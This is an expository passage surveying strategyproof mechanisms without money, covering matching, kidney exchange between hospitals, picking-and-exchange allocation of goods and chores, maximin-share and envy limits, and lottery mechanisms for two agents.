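The matching can contain only one of the two valuable edges. BC leaves room for agent 2's edge, so the mechanism selects BC and DE. If agent 1 hides BC, the mechanism selects CD, which blocks DE, and then adds AB and EF. On average over the random shift, an edge contributes 47.4% of its worth, so agent 1's expected value rises from 2.70 to 3.65, a factor of 1.35.

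Cembrano and colleagues prove that no agent can gain by a factor of more than (b + 1)/(b − 1), which is 1.426 for base b = 5.7. Because an edge has only two endpoints, each hidden edge can account for at most two extra edges of its owner in each lower class. These extra edges add at most 2/b of the hidden edge's contribution in the next class, 2/b² in the class below that, and so on, for a total of at most 2/(b − 1).

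BucketQuota's guarantee accounts for two losses, one from selecting edges and one from rounding their worth. Every edge of an optimal matching is either selected or shares a vertex with a selected edge of the same or a higher class, because otherwise the mechanism could have added it and dropped only edges from lower classes. Each selected edge has two vertices, so it touches at most two optimal edges. The selected edges are therefore worth at least half as much as the optimal ones when each worth is rounded down to the lower end of its class. Rounding preserves an average share of (b − 1)/(b ln b), which is the 47.4% in the example. Without the random shift, every edge could lie just below a class boundary and lose most of its worth to rounding.

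### Turning a limited gain into none

The conversion described earlier, for approximate versions of Equal-Utility, now removes the remaining gain. Suppose no agent can gain by more than a factor β. For an agent a, let u be its expected value when it reports its full list, and H the highest expected value it could get by reporting all or part of that list. The new mechanism draws a selection as before and then keeps each of a's selected items with probability

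H/(β · u).

This number lies between 1/β and 1 because H lies between u and βu. Removing edges from a matching leaves a matching, so the outcome is always feasible. The agent's expected value is now H/β, which the agent cannot raise by hiding edges.

In the example, H is 3.65 for agent 1 whether or not it reports BC, so its expected value is 2.56 either way. Agent 2 cannot gain by hiding its only edge, so its expected value falls by the full factor of 1.426, from 0.47 to 0.33. The converted mechanism is strategyproof only in expectation, and it achieves 2.89 out of a possible 7.7, or 38%.

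A higher base reduces what agents can gain by hiding edges but makes the classes coarser.

| Base b | Largest gain factor, β | Guarantee of BucketQuota | Guarantee after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.000 | 0.361 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 0.303 | 0.152 |
| 5.7 | 1.426 | 0.237 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 1.222 | 0.195 | 0.160 |

The gap between 0.166 and the upper limit of 0.914 is far wider than for edges of equal worth.

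Cembrano and colleagues prove the result for all 2-exchange systems, a class that includes matchings. In these systems, any items from one feasible set can be added to another by removing at most two items for each item added, and no item has to be removed to make room for more than two others. The class also includes b-matchings, in which each employee may join a limited number of projects rather than just one, and telescope scheduling where each proposal requests one unit of time in its own window. The knapsack is not a 2-exchange system, because a single large item may displace any number of small ones.

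### Jobs and machines with capacities

In the generalised assignment problem, each machine has a capacity, and a job's size and value can both differ from one machine to the next. Everyone knows these numbers, but only a job's owner knows which machines can run it.

Dughmi and Ghosh let each agent own one job. If a job is worth the same on every machine, the optimal assignment is strategyproof as long as a fixed rule breaks ties. An agent whose job is left out cannot get it assigned by hiding machines that could run it, because the original best assignment is still possible and hiding machines creates no new ones. The same is true of matchings when every edge is worth 1 and each agent owns a single job. The ring causes a loss only because its agents can win several edges.

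With capacities, finding the optimum can take a very long time. Dughmi and Ghosh give fast lotteries for this case. These start with an assignment that may split jobs between machines, then use it to randomly choose one that keeps each job whole. They guarantee 1/2 of the optimum if neither a job's size nor its value depends on the machine, and 1/4 if only one of them does. In the general case, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/log n for n jobs.

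Dughmi and Ghosh left open whether a constant guarantee was possible, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is. Their mechanism chooses one of three procedures with equal probability. One considers only jobs that would take up a large part of a machine and gives each machine at most one, starting with the most valuable pairs of job and machine. Another considers only small jobs and limits their number per machine so that they always fit.

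The remaining procedure, also for small jobs, uses stable matching. Jobs apply to the machines where they are worth most, and each machine keeps the applicants with the highest value per unit of size. Because the machines have limited capacity, a job can sometimes gain by leaving a machine out of its report. Chen and colleagues therefore run the matching only on a random test group, as in their knapsack mechanism, and use the result to set a minimum value per unit of size for each machine. The other jobs then choose in a fixed order, each taking the machine where it is worth most among those that have room and whose minimum it meets. The mechanism is universally strategyproof, but its guarantee is again only some positive constant.

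For agents who own several jobs, which these results don't cover, Cembrano and colleagues give a lottery whose guarantee is proportional to 1/log k for k jobs. It is the first guarantee in this setting. They round the job sizes and reduce the problem to a logarithmic number of b-matchings. When the jobs on a machine are all about the same size, its capacity is just a limit on their number.

### Kidney exchange between two hospitals

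Kidney exchange is also a matching problem, but the agents are hospitals, and they own vertices instead of edges. Each vertex is a patient–donor pair, and an edge joins two pairs if each donor can give to the other patient. A hospital counts all its own patients who receive a kidney, including those it matches internally after hiding them. This makes hiding more attractive, and the limit for deterministic mechanisms with two agents falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

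*Mix and Match* proves this with seven pairs in a row, each compatible only with its neighbours. Hospital 1 owns pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital 2 owns pairs 2, 3 and 7. Because seven is odd, at least one patient goes without a kidney.

- If that patient belongs to hospital 1, the hospital can hide pairs 5 and 6 and match them with each other. Two exchanges are still possible among pairs 1 to 4, and they would give hospital 1 four transplants in total instead of at most three. A strategyproof mechanism can therefore carry out only one.
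- If the patient belongs to hospital 2, the hospital can hide pairs 2 and 3. Two exchanges are possible among pairs 4 to 7, and they would give hospital 2 three transplants instead of at most two. Again, a strategyproof mechanism can carry out only one.

A deterministic mechanism called Match reaches the limit. Among the matchings that make as many exchanges as possible within each hospital, it picks the one with the most exchanges overall.

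*An improved 2-agent kidney exchange mechanism* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia, 2015) raises the guarantee to 2/3 with a lottery called Weight-and-Match. It gives edges within a hospital a weight of 1 and edges between hospitals a weight of 1/2. It then picks a maximum-weight matching with either the fewest edges or the most, each with probability 1/2. The version with the fewest edges is Match, which can lose half of the exchanges only where the other version loses none. Elsewhere, neither version loses more than a third.

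On the seven pairs, Weight-and-Match always selects 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, so hospital 1 gets three transplants. If hospital 1 hides pairs 5 and 6, the lottery selects either 2–3 alone or both 1–2 and 3–4. Hospital 1 then gets either no transplants or two from the lottery, plus two of its own, for a total of two or four and an average of three. By hiding the pairs, it loses one transplant in the first case and gains one in the second. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the hospital's loss in the version with the fewest edges is always at least as large as its gain in the other.

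An earlier proposal, Flip-and-Match, tosses a coin to choose between Match and a matching with the most exchanges possible. It guarantees 3/4 of the maximum number of exchanges in expectation, but Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with nine pairs in a row in which one hospital can gain by hiding two of its pairs.

They also prove that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee more than 4/5 of the maximum number of transplants. On the seven pairs, at most six patients receive a kidney, so suppose hospital 1 expects at most 4 − u transplants and hospital 2 at most 2 + u, with u between 0 and 1. When hospital 1 hides pairs 5 and 6, a strategyproof lottery can carry out two exchanges with probability at most 1 − u/2, so it achieves at most 1 − u/4 of the maximum. When hospital 2 hides pairs 2 and 3, the lottery can match pair 7 with probability at most u, and hospital 1 expects at most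 2 + u transplants. If hospital 1 then also hides pairs 4 and 5, the lottery can match only pairs 6 and 7, again with probability at most u, so it achieves at most u of the maximum. The smaller of 1 − u/4 and u is at most 4/5. For universally strategyproof lotteries, the limit is 2/3.

| Two agents | Deterministic guarantee | Deterministic limit | Lottery guarantee | Lottery limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
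| Agents own edges of equal worth | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
| Hospitals own patient–donor pairs | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 |

### More than two hospitals

Match is no longer strategyproof with three hospitals. The randomized mechanism in *Mix and Match* achieves universal strategyproofness by assigning each hospital to one of two groups at random and allowing exchanges only within a hospital or between the groups. It guarantees a 1/2-approximation for any number of hospitals. The paper gives no deterministic mechanism with a constant guarantee for three or more hospitals and conjectures that none exists.

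Simulations with realistic blood types and tissue compatibilities give much better averages. With two hospitals of 100 pairs each, the lottery achieved 97% of the optimum, compared with 94% when both hospitals first matched as many pairs as they could internally and submitted only the rest. With ten hospitals of 30 pairs each, it achieved 85%, compared with 91% when hospitals matched internally first. In the larger simulation, forbidding exchanges between hospitals in the same group therefore lost more matches than this form of hiding. The comparison does not show which system is better, because the hospitals' behaviour in the simulation is not an equilibrium, and they might hide their pairs in more damaging ways.

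## Dividing items that nobody owns: picking and exchanging

Two siblings dividing the contents of their parents' house can both see every item, but neither knows how much the other wants each one. An agent now lies by misreporting how much it values an item, rather than by hiding or inventing one.

Let m be the number of items. Each agent has a positive value for every item, and a bundle, meaning any set of items, is worth the sum of its items' values. Agents may report any positive values. The mechanism is deterministic and must hand out every item, so each agent gets exactly what the other does not. Take four items with these values:

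| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Agents can gain by lying under familiar methods here. If the agents take turns and agent 2 goes first, honest choices give agent 2 items a and c, worth 8. But agent 1 doesn't want a, so agent 2 can safely take d first and a later, for a total of 9. Under cut-and-choose, agent 1 divides the items as evenly as possible and agent 2 takes the half it prefers. If agent 1 is honest, the halves are a and d, and b and c, and agent 1 gets b and c, worth 9. If agent 1 instead reports values that make a and c together equal to b and d, agent 2 takes a and c, leaving agent 1 with b and d, worth 13.

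In *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2018; conference version 2017), Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues proved that a strategyproof mechanism for two agents can do only two things: let an agent pick a bundle from a fixed menu, and swap fixed bundles if both agents gain. Before that, a complete description existed only for two agents and two items.

### Picking

A picking mechanism splits the items into two groups, one for each agent to pick from, and either group may be empty. Each group has a menu, a fixed list of bundles of that group's items. Agent 1 gets the bundle on its menu that it reports valuing most, and agent 2 gets the rest of that group. In the other group, agent 2 picks in the same way and agent 1 gets the rest. Every item in a group appears in at least one bundle on that group's menu, but no item appears in all of them.

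For example, let all four items form agent 1's group, with three bundles on the menu: a and b, b and c, or d alone. These are worth 7, 9 and 8 to agent 1, so agent 1 gets b and c. Agent 2 gets a and d, which it also values at 9.

### Exchanging

An exchange mechanism gives each agent a fixed set of items, its endowment. It has a fixed list of deals, each of which swaps a bundle from agent 1's endowment for a bundle from agent 2's. No item appears in more than one deal. The mechanism makes a swap if both agents gain and never makes one if either agent loses.

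Suppose agent 1 starts with a and b and agent 2 with c and d. One deal swaps a for d, and the other swaps b for c. The first raises agent 1's value by 6 and agent 2's by 3, so the mechanism makes it. The second would lower agent 1's value by 1, so the mechanism leaves b and c where they are. Agent 1 ends up with b and d, worth 13, and agent 2 with a and c, worth 8.

Deals that share an item would give the agents a reason to lie. Suppose agent 1 starts with a, agent 2 starts with c and d, and the mechanism may swap a for either c or d. Both swaps benefit both agents, but agent 1 would rather get d, and agent 2 would rather give up c. If the mechanism chooses d, agent 2 can claim to value d at 7, which leaves only the swap for c. If the mechanism chooses c, agent 1 can claim to value c at only 1, which leaves only the swap for d.

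### Why these mechanisms are strategyproof

A picking-exchange mechanism splits the items into a picking part and an exchange part and runs both in parallel. We first assume that no agent values two different bundles equally.

In the picking part, agent 1's report affects only which bundle it gets from its own menu, and an honest report gets it the best one. In the exchange part, agent 1 cannot force a swap that agent 2 refuses. By lying, it can only block swaps that would benefit it or agree to swaps that would harm it. No two deals share an item, so the mechanism can decide each deal separately. Since values are additive, agent 1 cannot make up for a loss in one part or deal with a gain in another. The same argument applies to agent 2.

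If agent 1 values two bundles on its menu equally, the mechanism can safely break the tie in a fixed order. If it instead picked the bundle that leaves agent 2 with less value according to agent 2's report, agent 2 could gain by misstating which leftovers it prefers.

### Why nothing else is strategyproof

Amanatidis and colleagues base their proof on what each agent can be sure of getting. An agent strongly desires a set of items S if each item in S is worth more to it than all the items outside S together. An agent controls S if it gets all of S whenever it strongly desires S, whatever the other agent reports.

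Suppose both agents strongly desire S, and the mechanism gives all of S to agent 1. If agent 2 could get even one item from S by changing its report, it would gain by lying, because that item is worth more to it than everything it had before. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore leave S with agent 1 whatever agent 2 reports. If agent 1 then switched to any other values under which it strongly desires S and lost an item from S, it would do better to go back to its old report. Agent 1 therefore controls S.

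If both agents strongly want the same single item, one of them must get it. So every item has exactly one agent who controls it.

We can tell which kind of mechanism is in use from the largest sets that an agent controls. In the picking example, agent 1's largest controlled sets are the three bundles on its menu, which have no item in common. In the exchange example, the only such set is agent 1's endowment, which contains a and b. In general, an agent's endowment consists of the items common to all of its largest controlled sets, and removing the endowment from any of these sets leaves a bundle on the agent's menu.

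The rest of the proof shows that the mechanism must use these menus and endowments as described. For example, Amanatidis and colleagues show that an agent never accepts a worse bundle from its menu in return for items from elsewhere. They do this by changing the reports step by step until a strategyproof mechanism would have to give the same item to both agents. For the endowments, they look at the smallest bundles that ever change hands. They show that each has exactly one counterpart and that no two overlap, because overlapping deals would lead to the kind of disagreement described above. Every larger exchange is a combination of these small ones, and the mechanism makes each small exchange if both agents gain from it.

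Very few of these mechanisms are also Pareto-efficient. In one, a fixed agent gets everything. In another, a fixed agent picks all but one of the items. In the last, one agent starts with a single item and the other with all the rest, and they can swap their entire endowments.

### What control costs in fairness

An allocation is envy-free if neither agent prefers the other's bundle, and proportional if each agent gets what it considers at least half of the total value. With indivisible items, there may be no allocation of either kind, for example when there is only one item. No deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee even an allocation reasonably close to the fairest one that exists, because each item has an agent that controls it.

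Suppose there are five items and agent 1 controls the first. Agent 1 values it at 5 and the others at 1 each, while agent 2 values it at 1,000 and the others at 1 each. Agent 1 strongly desires the first item and so gets it. Agent 2 gets at most the other four items, worth 0.4% of its total value. If the agents swapped these bundles, agent 1 would have 44% of its total value and agent 2 would have almost all of its own.

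A weaker standard is the maximin share, the value an agent could secure by dividing the items into two bundles and receiving the worse one. In the example, agent 2's best division puts the first item in one bundle and the other four in the second, so its maximin share is only 4, which is exactly what it gets. Cut-and-choose gives both agents their full maximin share if they are honest.

A mechanism with a useful guarantee in terms of the maximin share can let each agent control single items, but not two items together. Suppose agent 1 controls two items, and both agents value each of these at 1,000 and every other item at 1. Agent 2's maximin share is then at least 1,000, but agent 2 gets neither of the valuable items.

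This leaves very few mechanisms. A menu can contain only single items, and with three or more items no swaps are possible. The designer splits the items into two groups, one of which may be empty. Each agent gets its favourite item from its own group and everything the other agent leaves in the other group.

### The best maximin guarantee for two agents

The simplest of these mechanisms puts all the items in agent 1's group, so that agent 1 takes one item and agent 2 gets the rest. With at least two items, it guarantees each agent a share of

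1/⌊m/2⌋

of its maximin share, where ⌊m/2⌋ is half the number of items, rounded down.

Agent 2 always gets at least its maximin share. Agent 1 takes an item from only one of the two bundles in the division that determines this share, so agent 2 gets all of the other bundle, which is worth at least the maximin share. In agent 1's own best division, one bundle contains at most ⌊m/2⌋ items, and none of them is worth more than the item agent 1 takes, which is its favourite. Agent 1's maximin share is therefore at most ⌊m/2⌋ times the value of that item.

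Amanatidis and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a larger fraction of the maximin share. When all the items are in one group, the agent who picks reaches this limit if it values them almost equally. With ten items worth about 1 each, it gets one item, while its maximin share is about 5.

Now suppose both groups contain items, and agent 1's group contains k of them. Agent 1 values each item in its own group at about 1. In agent 2's group, agent 1 values one item at k and the others at almost nothing. That item is also agent 2's favourite in the group, so agent 2 takes it. Agent 1 could have divided the items into its own group and the rest, so its maximin share is about k, but it gets only about 1. The same can happen to agent 2. Since one of the groups contains at least half of the items, splitting the items into two groups cannot improve the guarantee.

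The guarantee therefore falls towards zero as the number of items grows. The best earlier limit for two agents was 1/2, whatever the number of items. Apart from ties, the remaining mechanisms use only each agent's favourite item in its own group, so asking agents how much better one item is than another does not help. Lotteries avoid this decline. The best lottery guarantees two thirds of the maximin share in every draw, and Babaioff and Frosh (2026) proved in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* that this is the limit for two agents.

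### Envy up to a few items

An allocation is envy-free up to one item if, whenever one agent envies the other, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Taking turns achieves this for any number of items if the agents are honest. Deterministic strategyproof mechanisms can achieve it for up to four items but not for five or more.

With four items, the designer makes one group of two for each agent. Each agent takes the item it prefers from its own group and leaves the other item to the other agent. Removing the item that agent 2 took from its own group would leave agent 2 with only the item that agent 1 rejected, so agent 1 would not envy agent 2. The same holds with the agents swapped.

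With five items, at least one group has three or more. Suppose agent 1's group has three items, which agent 1 values at 1.1, 1 and 1, and agent 2's group has two, which agent 1 values at 1 and 0.01. If agent 1 takes the item it values at 1.1, and agent 2 takes the item from its own group that agent 1 values at 1, then agent 1 values its own bundle at 1.11 and agent 2's at 3. Removing any one item from agent 2's bundle still leaves 2, which is more than 1.11.

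Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, consider allocations in which envy disappears after adding at most u items to the envious agent's bundle and removing at most v from the other agent's. They prove that, for any u and v, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism for two agents can guarantee such an allocation when there are 6u + 6v + 2 or more items. For u = v = 5, this means 62 or more items.

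Their proof again relies on control. If agent 1 controlled u + v + 1 items and both agents cared almost only about those, agent 1 could get all of them. Adding u items to agent 2's bundle and removing v from agent 1's would still leave agent 2 with one fewer valuable item than agent 1. So no agent can control a set of more than u + v items.

Suppose agent 1 cares almost only about the items in its own group and endowment. It gets at most u + v of them, and agent 2 gets the rest. The allowed changes add u to agent 1's count and take v from agent 2's. For the envy to disappear, agent 1's group and endowment together can contain little more than 3(u + v) items. The same limit applies to agent 2's group and endowment, so the total cannot be much above 6(u + v).

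These limits apply to deterministic mechanisms in the worst case. Bu and Tao show that a mechanism that tosses a coin can achieve envy-freeness up to one item for two agents. Halpern and colleagues obtain full envy-freeness with high probability when values are drawn at random.

### Chores

Some items, such as household chores, are burdens, and each agent wants to minimize the cost of its bundle. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) show in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* that all the results above carry over to such items when there are two agents. The designer treats the reported costs as values, runs a mechanism for desirable items and then gives each agent the other's bundle.

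This preserves strategyproofness. An honest report maximises the true cost to the agent of the bundle the mechanism first selects for it. After the swap, the agent does all the chores outside that bundle, so its cost is as low as any report could make it. The construction also turns a mechanism for chores into one for desirable items. Every deterministic strategyproof mechanism for two agents and indivisible chores is therefore also a picking-exchange mechanism, in which agents choose the lowest-cost bundle from a menu and swap when doing so lowers both agents' costs.

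The fairness limits also extend to chores. For chores, the maximin share is the lowest cost an agent could secure by dividing the chores into two bundles and doing the costlier one. If a mechanism guarantees a fraction α of the maximin share for desirable items, its counterpart for chores guarantees each agent a cost of at most (2 − α) times that agent's maximin share. The lowest multiple that a deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee is therefore 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋.

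For chores, the best picking mechanism lets agent 1 name one chore to avoid and makes it do all the others. With ten equally unpleasant chores, agent 1 does nine, which is 1.8 times its maximin share of five. With four chores, the lowest multiple of the maximin share that any mechanism can guarantee is exactly 3/2. Earlier work had shown only that it was at least 4/3.

| Number of items | Share of the maximin share, desirable items | Multiple of the maximin share, chores | Envy-free up to one item? |
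| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | possible |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | possible |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | impossible |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | impossible |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.98 | impossible |

### Three or more agents

With two agents, each item goes to one or the other, so neither agent can change what the other gets without changing its own bundle. Economists call mechanisms with this property non-bossy. With three agents, a strategyproof mechanism can be bossy. For example, agent 1 might take its favourite item, while its ranking of the remaining items decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 picks next. Agent 1 has no reason to lie about that ranking, because it doesn't affect which item agent 1 gets.

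The limits for two agents do not automatically carry over to three. The two-agent characterisation requires the mechanism to hand out every item, but if we look only at what a three-agent mechanism gives agents 1 and 2, the items that go to agent 3 are missing. This matters because a mechanism that can throw items away might be fairer than one that cannot.

Amanatidis and colleagues describe a large family of strategyproof mechanisms for any number of agents. Each agent has its own menu and endowment, and a deal can involve several agents at once. After an agent picks from its menu, another mechanism divides the remaining items among the other agents, and which mechanism is used may depend on which items remain. They point out that other strategyproof mechanisms exist outside this family, and that knowing who controls which items is no longer enough to describe all strategyproof mechanisms.

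In *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024) prove that if no agent values two bundles equally, a deterministic, non-bossy and neutral mechanism is strategyproof only if the agents pick in a fixed order and each takes a fixed number of items. Neutral means that renaming the items changes only the names in the outcome. The result holds for any number of agents, even if the mechanism may discard items. The proof treats discarded items as the bundle of an extra agent who takes whatever is left at the end.

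For n agents, the maximin share is the value of the worst bundle when an agent divides the items into n bundles as well as it can. With at least n + 2 items, the best guarantee for these mechanisms is

1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋,

which for two agents is the familiar 1/⌊m/2⌋. The designer achieves it by letting every agent but the last take one item and giving the last agent the rest. With three agents and eleven items, the guarantee is 1/5. If incentives do not matter, by contrast, Babaioff and Frosh report that a guarantee of 7/9 is possible for any number of agents and items.

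Envy-freeness up to one item is even harder to achieve. Under the same conditions, the mechanism can hand out at most n + 1 items, so with three agents and eleven items it must throw away seven. With two agents, the limit is three items, not four, because the mechanism with two groups of two is not neutral.

It seems to be an open question whether a strategyproof mechanism for three or more agents could do better by being bossy or by treating items differently according to their names. Babaioff and Manaker Morag suggest dropping the non-bossiness and neutrality conditions one at a time.

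## Lotteries and total value when the items are unowned

A designer who wants the highest total value has to compare one agent's values with the other's. Without payments, the designer can't learn how those values compare from the agents' reports. Multiplying all of an agent's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks bundles or lotteries. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore give the agent an equally good outcome whether it reports the original values or the multiplied ones, because otherwise it would always send the report that gets it the better outcome.

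This rules out any guarantee for deterministic mechanisms. Each item has an agent who controls it, as explained in the previous section. If agent 1 controls a painting and cares about little else, agent 1 gets the painting, even if agent 2 values it 1,000 times as much.

A strategyproof lottery can guarantee at most 1/2 of the optimal total value. Suppose both agents have the same values, and agent 1's are then multiplied by a million. Nearly all of the optimal value now comes from agent 1, so a guarantee of α requires giving agent 1 about a fraction α of its total value in expectation. Strategyproofness requires the same expected fraction under agent 1's original values. The same argument applies to agent 2, and the two fractions cannot add up to more than 1.

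Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, therefore require each agent's values to sum to 1, which the designer can ensure by dividing each agent's reported values by their sum. An agent's value then measures how satisfied it is, from 0 with no items to 1 with all of them. Choosing this scale gives an agent who would barely enjoy the items the same weight as one who badly needs them.

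Tossing a fair coin for each item guarantees 1/2 on this scale. Each agent expects half of its total value, so the expected total is 1, and the optimum is at most 2. This method does worst when the agents want entirely different items.

Every strategyproof mechanism that treats the agents alike and allocates every item guarantees each agent, in expectation, at least half its value for the full set of items. An agent that copied the other's report would get each item with probability 1/2, so reporting truthfully must be worth at least as much to it.

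### From shares to probabilities

Much of this research concerns divisible items, such as computing time. The results carry over to indivisible items if a 70% share of an item becomes a 70% chance of getting it. Since values are additive, an agent's expected value from the lottery equals its value for the shares. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) proves that the lottery is strategyproof in expectation exactly when the rule for dividing the items is strategyproof.

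Different lotteries can give each agent the same probability of getting each item. Suppose each of two agents should get each of three items with probability 1/2. Tossing a separate coin for each item gives one agent everything a quarter of the time, while a single toss to decide who gets the first item and who gets the other two always gives both agents something. The agents' incentive to report honestly and the expected total value depend only on the probabilities, so the designer can choose those first and then look for the fairest lottery that produces them.

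### Buying one item with another

In Guo and Conitzer's mechanism, a coin toss makes one agent the buyer and gives it one unit of artificial money, which has no other use. The buyer spends it on probabilities of getting items, and the other agent gets whatever probability is left. Each item becomes more expensive as the buyer spends more on it. After the buyer has spent x on an item, the price per unit of probability is ax + b, where b is set so that the whole budget buys exactly one item outright. With a = 2, the price starts at about 0.31 and rises to about 2.31. With two items, the buyer's options include these:

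| Spent on item 1 | Spent on item 2 | Probability of item 1 | Probability of item 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.247 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.878 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.717 |

A buyer who moves a tenth of its budget to item 2 gives up 4.5 percentage points of item 1 and gains 24.7 points of item 2. This trade benefits a buyer who values item 1 four times as much as item 2, but not one who values it ten times as much. Rising prices therefore lead buyers to leave items they hardly want to the other agent.

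The mechanism is strategyproof for the same reason as the fixed menu in the previous section, except that this menu consists of probabilities instead of bundles. When the items are indivisible, a random draw turns these probabilities into an outcome, so reporting honestly maximizes an agent's expected value but may not be the best report for a particular draw.

Suppose agent 1 values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 0, while agent 2 values each item at 0.5. If agent 1 is the buyer, agent 1 gets item 1 and agent 2 gets item 2, for the optimal total of 1.5. If agent 2 is the buyer, it gets each item with probability 71.7%, which leaves agent 1 a 28.3% chance of item 1, for an expected total of 1. The average of the two cases is 1.25, or 83% of the optimum. Tossing a coin for each item achieves 67%.

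For two items, Guo and Conitzer prove that the guarantee of the version with a = 2 is between 0.828 and 0.829. They also compute an upper limit of 0.841 on the guarantee of any strategyproof mechanism that allocates every item. They restricted values to multiples of 1/50 and solved a linear programme for the best mechanism. Restricting the values cannot lower the best possible guarantee, so the limit also holds for arbitrary values.

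### The best guarantee for two items

In *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, Cheung (2016) solved a finer version of the programme, with multiples of 1/400, by checking only lies that change a report by one step. The limit fell to within a billionth of 5/6 (0.8333). Cheung then used patterns in the solution to derive a mechanism that guarantees exactly 5/6.

Let t₁ and t₂ be the two agents' values for item 1, so that their values for item 2 are 1 − t₁ and 1 − t₂. Agent 1 gets item 1 with probability

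1/2 + f(t₁) − f(t₂),

and agent 2 gets it otherwise. The same formula, with the values for item 2, applies to item 2. The function f is 0 up to t = 1/5, rises to 1/2 at t = 4/5 and stays there. In between, its slope f′ satisfies

t · f′(t) = (1 − t) · f′(1 − t).

This equation makes honesty optimal. The left side is the rate at which an agent gains on item 1 as it overstates its value for that item, and the right side is the rate at which it loses on item 2. The two rates are equal when the agent reports its true value. For example, an agent with t = 0.6 who exaggerates slightly gets 2 extra points of item 1 for every 3 points of item 2 it gives up, which leaves its expected value unchanged. Once its report reaches 0.7, it gives up 7 points of item 2 for every 3 extra points of item 1, so exaggerating further lowers its expected value.

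Cheung shows that this mechanism can also be described with artificial money. Both agents buy at once, and each faces prices that depend only on the other's report. Since neither can influence its own prices, honesty is again optimal. The hard part of designing these prices is ensuring that the agents together never buy more than 100% of an item.

A designer can do slightly better by sometimes giving an item to nobody, much as Equal-Utility sometimes leaves usable capacity empty. Cheung constructs a mechanism of this kind that guarantees 0.8337 and computes an upper limit of 0.8644. These limits come from computer calculations. The best limit that Cheung proves by hand is much weaker, at 0.9523.

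### More than two items

The guarantee of Guo and Conitzer's price mechanisms falls towards 1/2 as the number of items grows. For example, suppose a = 2, there are 101 items, and agent 2 wants only item 1. Agent 1 values item 1 at 0.069 and each of the others at 0.0093, so the others together are worth 0.931. Item 1 is worth 7.4 times as much to agent 1 as any other item, which is just enough for agent 1 to spend its whole budget on it.

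If agent 1 is the buyer, agent 2 gets a hundred items it doesn't want, and the total is 0.069. If agent 2 is the buyer, the total is the optimal 1.931. The average is 1, or 52% of the optimum. Other price schedules have the same problem, though it may take more items to produce it.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel report in *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money* that the ceiling of 1/2 applies to every mechanism that randomly selects one agent and lets it choose from a fixed menu. They exceed this ceiling with a mechanism called Partial Allocation, which uses both agents' reports and leaves some of the items unallocated.

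Partial Allocation first finds the division that maximises the product of the two agents' values, w₁ and w₂. Agent 1 then keeps a fraction w₂ of its part and agent 2 keeps a fraction w₁ of its own, so each ends up with a value of w₁ · w₂. Agent 1's final value is its true value for its part multiplied by agent 2's reported value, which is what the mechanism maximises if agent 1 reports honestly.

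Partial Allocation loses nothing when the agents want different items, because each agent then gets a value of 1. When the agents have identical values, each gets half of the value and then loses half of that, so the total is 0.5, while an even split achieves the maximum of 1. Cole and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism called Max, which uses whichever of Partial Allocation and an even split gives the higher total.

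Choosing the better of the two outcomes does not reward lying here, because the two agents always agree on which one is better. An honest agent gets 1/2 or the largest possible product, whichever is greater, and cannot get more by lying. In other settings, this kind of choice often rewards lying, as the section on invented items showed.

Max guarantees 2/3 of the optimal total, s. The even split yields 1. In the optimum, the agents' values add up to s and neither exceeds 1, so their product is at least s − 1, and Partial Allocation therefore yields at least 2(s − 1). The even split achieves at least 2/3 of s if s is at most 3/2, and Partial Allocation does if s is larger. In the example with an optimum of 1.5, both yield exactly 1, which is 2/3 of the optimum.

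Cheung raises the guarantee to 0.678 by mixing Max with two versions of Partial Allocation that give one agent's value more weight than the other's. On the same example, the mixture achieves 67.8%.

The limits for two items also apply to more items, since all the others might be worthless to both agents.

| Mechanism | Number of items | Always hands out everything? | Guarantee | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
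| Coin toss for each item | any | yes | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Rising prices, a = 2 | two | yes | 0.828 | 0.833 |
| Cheung's formula | two | yes | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Cheung's version with discarding | two | no | 0.834 | 0.864 |
| Max | any | no | 0.667 | 0.864 |
| Cheung's mixture | any | no | 0.678 | 0.864 |

For indivisible items, the guarantees in the table apply to the expected total value. In a single draw, both agents may get the items they want least.

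### Average performance with random values

Halpern and colleagues ask how well strategyproof mechanisms do on average. In their model, each agent's value for each item is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the agents' values are comparable without rescaling. They prove that for some distributions, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism for two agents can achieve an expected total of more than

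(2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854,

of the expected optimum. This covers picking, exchanging and any combination of the two.

Picking loses value because the agent who picks doesn't know what the other agent wants. In the distribution that Halpern and colleagues use, an item is worth 1 with probability 0.586 and otherwise almost always 0. Very rarely, it is a jackpot, worth so much that jackpots add 0.414 to the average value, bringing it to 1.

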